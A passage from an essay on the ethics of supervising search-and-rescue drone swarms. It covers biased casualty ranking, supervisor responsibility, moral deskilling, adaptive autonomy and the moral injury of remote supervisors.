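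Next, software combines the readings into a score for each casualty and ranks them. If the score measures the estimated likelihood that the readings come from a living person, the woman might get 95 and the man 40. He is in greater danger, but he is harder to detect because he is covered, cold and still. Ranking by this score can therefore put some of the most badly injured people near the bottom of the list. A separate urgency score would help, but it would depend on the same unreliable readings.

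The supervisor sees an amber icon marked "40". She can't tell from it that the heat came from an arm, or whether the software measured a heart rate or filled in a missing value. The label "casualty" suggests that someone needs help, while "anomaly" suggests she can check later. If the drones report 120 possible casualties an hour, she has 30 seconds for each and will probably spend most of her time at the top of the list.

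Longo warns that the log may then show that she approved a category but not how uncertain it was. If the man dies, an investigator will find little beyond her approval, and she could easily become a moral crumple zone.

### When detectable comes to mean eligible

Longo also worries that "being visible to the system" may gradually come to mean "being eligible for rescue". This can happen without anyone deciding it, as crews go where the icons are, the emergency service writes its procedures around them, and officials later judge the operation by how many icons the crews reached.

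Suppose an earthquake leaves 90 survivors, 60 in the open and 30 inside or under buildings. The drones find 54 of those in the open and six of the others. If crews reach all 60, the service can truthfully report that it rescued everyone it detected, even though it missed 30 survivors, 24 of them inside or under buildings.

The drones may still be worth using. Without them, crews searching one building at a time might have rescued 28 people in the open and 12 from the buildings, or 40 altogether. The swarm saves 20 more people, but it lowers the chance of rescue for people inside from 40% to 20%. The service could keep much of the gain and reduce the unfairness by reserving some crews for buildings without icons. Shading the areas on the map that the drones could not see into would also help, because they look empty if left blank.

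Longo argues that better displays won't be enough if the log still records only approvals, nor will better logs if the public account equates detection with need. He is probably right, because each of these errors can remain after the others are corrected. He also distinguishes finding people from recognising their situation as a public problem. A drone can map flood damage accurately without showing that one neighbourhood had worse flood defences than the next.

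### Replacing the question about control

Longo thinks the usual question, whether the supervisor stays in control, assumes a person who can always intervene deliberately and with a full picture of the situation. Nobody supervising forty drones can do that. He prefers a more modest account of responsibility, the "traffic-participation view" that the philosopher Maureen Sie presented in *Self-Knowledge and the Minimal Conditions of Responsibility* (2014). A driver who brakes for a child seldom deliberates first, but people still hold her responsible because she can generally recognise what matters on the road, respond to it and answer for how she drives.

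For a swarm, the question is whether the organisation keeps its supervisors able to do those three things. Longo wants to protect an ability he calls "response-ability". He suggests displays that show evidence against the software's ranking, a notice that tells the supervisor her current role, and logs that record the reasons she had at the time.

After a failure, reviewers would also distinguish three explanations, which Longo takes from Sie. The supervisor may have passed over the man under the balcony because sixty other casualties were waiting (overload), because she chose to watch a football match instead (a culpable breach), or because she thought crews should help the nearest people first (a reasonable disagreement about the rule). Reviewers should be careful with the first explanation, because "overload" describes the supervisor's state even when her manager caused it.

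The proposal lowers the standard less than it seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), blame usually requires only adequate control and knowledge. Meaningful human control doesn't require a person to direct every drone, as Longo accepts. He is partly arguing against a position few people hold.

The proposal could lower the standard in one respect, though, because it concerns what people can generally do, while a death usually raises questions about a particular decision. A supervisor may be very good at her job and still have had no chance to notice the man under the balcony at four in the morning. Her general ability is no reason to blame her for that death, and it doesn't show that anyone understood what the swarm was doing that night. But the proposal demands more of the organisation than the usual one does,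 because the organisation has to train people, review their decisions and improve their displays for years instead of just giving someone a stop button.

A company could use the proposal to excuse a high control ratio by saying that nobody expects continuous control, that its supervisors are well trained and that it reviews every mission afterwards. Longo sets no limit on waiting time or the number of drones that would contradict this. A regulator could prevent the excuse by testing each ability at the ratio the company wants. To test recognition, it could plant casualties that the software ranks too low and count how many the supervisors notice. To test response, it could measure how long a correction takes to reach the drones. To test answerability, it could pick some decisions the next day and ask the supervisor to explain them from a recording of her screen.

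Meeting the test of answerability would be expensive at high ratios of drones to supervisors. A supervisor who makes 120 decisions an hour makes 960 in eight hours. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 5% of those decisions takes another eight hours. If the company doubles the number of drones and decisions, it must pay for twice as much review or review half as large a share. A company that claims to maintain answerability at a high ratio should be able to show what it spends on review.

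### Judgement without hard cases

A supervisor's ability can also decline slowly. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, warned that automation could cause "moral deskilling", in which people lose moral skill through lack of practice. Her argument starts from Aristotle's view that people learn to act well by doing it repeatedly, and by learning from mistakes and from people who already do it well. If machines take over the decisions, people get less practice. But a supervisor needs experience of making such decisions herself to deserve the authority to override them. Automation can therefore remove the experience that would make her a useful safeguard.

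Vallor's argument about soldiers also applies to rescue. The first supervisors of rescue swarms will probably have spent years on the ground deciding whom to dig out first. Their successors may have seen only ranked icons, so the damage might not appear for a decade or more. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decline of a skill someone already had, and suggests restoring the lost practice. That could work for the first supervisors, but their successors would never have had the skill and would have to be taught it, preferably before the last experienced supervisors retire.

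Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that moral skill depends so heavily on one kind of experience. He discusses Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who tried to stop the My Lai massacre in 1968 by landing between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops. Hovd points out that Thompson had been active in his church and the scouts, and came from a disciplined family that opposed racism. His courage probably owed as much to that background as to his experience of war. This is good reason to think that a decent person will still care about casualties she sees only on a screen, but weaker reason to think she will know that the quietest casualty may be the worst injured, which people usually learn on the job.

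Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from changes in institutions than from changes in people's characters. He compares a deskilled person to a basketball player who loses an advantage because the league changes its rules, although she plays as well as before. A swarm supervisor might similarly keep her judgement but lose her radio link to the crews, or her authority to hold a drone over a doubtful spot. Hovd's explanation fits Longo's emphasis on organisations. It also suggests quicker remedies, since a service can restore a radio link faster than a supervisor can gain ten years of experience.

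Experience from Ukraine also suggests that distance alone doesn't destroy moral judgement. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still play a crucial role there, citing the moral performance of drone pilots. But pilots who fly one drone make many decisions themselves, so their experience offers little reassurance about a supervisor who mostly approves a swarm's suggestions.

### Evidence from aviation and medicine

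Vallor acknowledged that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question, and there is still little direct evidence about moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews. Research on other skills gives a rough idea of what to expect.

In the best-known aviation study, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their finding that automation leaves manual skills mostly intact but weakens the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A swarm supervisor needs these weakened skills most, and her job includes almost no manual work.

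Medical researchers have studied software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that experienced doctors in Poland did without the software in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after it was gone. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, which can become cancerous, and the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

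| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish fall may be real, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that changes in the patients or the season could also explain it. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* add that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group after the software was removed, but their trial was small. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a fall of roughly five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an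 initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with such software did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

The medical evidence is therefore mixed, and it may understate the risk for swarm supervisors. A doctor who uses the software still guides the camera and examines the bowel wall, so she keeps practising most of the skill, whereas a supervisor who receives ranked icons no longer does the searching. Researchers can also count outcomes in colonoscopy, but reasonable people may disagree about whom to rescue first. The studies of pilots and doctors did not test that kind of moral judgement.

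Disasters are also rare, so a supervisor might get little practice even without automation. Suppose she faces ten hard choices in each of two disasters a year. If the swarm takes over half of the twenty, a one-day exercise with ten well-designed cases would bring the number back to twenty. In a later article that Hovd quotes, Vallor doubts that people can acquire military virtues in a simulator. Hovd replies that most modern soldiers see too little war to acquire them in combat either, so they must be building on something they already have. If Hovd is right, exercises seem worth trying, provided that supervisors have to defend their choices to someone with field experience.

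Leaving some real decisions with the supervisor would also help. Longo cites experiments on triage (sorting casualties by urgency) suggesting that people stay more engaged and follow ethical rules better when software advises them or takes on delegated tasks than when it does the triage itself.

### When the swarm takes over

STEADFAST is exploring adaptive autonomy, a method that may work against this. Software estimates the supervisor's workload from body sensors, as at Fort Campbell, and sometimes also from brain activity or eye movements. If the estimate gets too high, the swarm takes over some of her tasks. The University of Southampton's *FAST-PI* project plans something similar, using brain signals that occur when a person sees a machine do something undesirable.

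Such monitoring could be of considerable benefit. Longo cites studies suggesting that it can help prevent overload and fatigue. A supervisor with sixty casualties waiting should not have to worry about which drone needs a new battery.

But a supervisor's heart may also race because she is choosing between two families. If adaptive autonomy software interprets this as overload, it will take the decision from her while she is exercising the judgement she is there to provide. Her pulse will then slow, and the system may record the takeover as a success. Such takeovers could also cause moral deskilling, because they would remove the cases from which she learns most.

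Even a fairly accurate estimate of overload could produce many unnecessary takeovers. Suppose a supervisor is overloaded for 5% of an eight-hour shift, and the software checks her every minute and is right 90% of the time. It will correctly report overload about 22 times and wrongly report it about 46 times, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce unnecessary takeovers, but it would also delay help when she needs it.

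The supervisor may not know that the swarm has taken over some of her tasks, or why. She might just see fewer icons and assume that fewer people need help. Longo warns that she may rely on the system too much because it measures her closely while she can't inspect how it works. She should be able to see which tasks the swarm has taken and why, and to take them back. The log should record who had control at each moment, or she may have to answer for a decision the swarm made while she was supposedly resting.

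Another risk is that supervisors always delegate the same task to the swarm. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people may lose a narrow skill if it is routinely the first they delegate, and finds no sure way to prevent this. Supervisors are likely to delegate the ranking of casualties first because it takes so much attention. An emergency service could reserve that task for people and have the swarm manage routes and batteries instead.

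Adaptive autonomy also gives the employer a detailed record of a worker's stress. Longo expects that managers may come to use data collected for safety to rank productivity or decide promotions. A supervisor can hardly refuse the sensors freely if she might lose her job for it. The software may also misread neurodivergent people if its makers trained it on data from other people, and a false reading could count against them in a fitness check. Deleting the data after each shift and banning its use in personnel decisions would prevent many of these problems, but someone outside the company would need to enforce those rules.

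Simpler measures may provide most of the benefit. The number of waiting casualties and the time since the supervisor last looked at each drone are good signs of overload, and measuring them requires no sensors on her body. They don't reveal exhaustion or distress, but limits on working hours would help with those. The service could also respond to overload by calling in a second supervisor. A cost-conscious company will prefer to have the swarm absorb the overload, and may then assign each supervisor more drones and let overloads happen more often.

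### Moral injury at a distance

Supervisors may also be left with moral injury after their shift ends, which is psychological harm from guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article on autonomous weapons, treats moral injury as damage to a person's character, which would make it a threat to judgement as well as to health.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states must use sufficiently capable autonomous weapons, partly to spare soldiers moral and psychological risk. Longo's evidence that distance doesn't reliably protect drone crews counts against this. He suggests this protection can fail because crews may watch a person closely for hours without being able to help, and because they don't share the danger that might make their own role feel justified. They can also feel in command while the information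 keeps coming, then powerless when a sensor fails.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A weapon that needed nobody to watch it could spare its crew some of this harm, but a supervised swarm still needs someone to watch it. It is also unclear how far the military evidence applies to rescue. A supervisor searching for survivors kills nobody, so she may suffer less than a strike crew, but she may also watch a trapped person's heat fade while every rescue crew is busy elsewhere. Longo gives no figures for how often either group suffers moral injury.

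Close-up footage helps the supervisor see a casualty as a person, but it also exposes her to more suffering. Replacing it with icons might reduce the exposure, but icons leave out much of what she needs to judge well. It would be better to show the footage when a decision depends on it and limit the hours she spends watching. If she rests for one hour after every two at the screen, each desk needs one and a half people, so a ratio of one supervisor to 40 drones becomes one to about 27.

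An employer can easily overlook the harm if it doesn't pay for those extra hours. If a supervisor falls ill a year later, the employer may have recorded only that she resigned, or nothing at all if her contract ended with the disaster. The employer should therefore pay for care after the contract ends. It could also tell supervisors what happened to the people they found, and have a senior officer share the decision when there are too few crews. Neither step would remove the grief, but a supervisor who knows why nobody could reach the man under the balcony may be less likely to conclude that she failed him.
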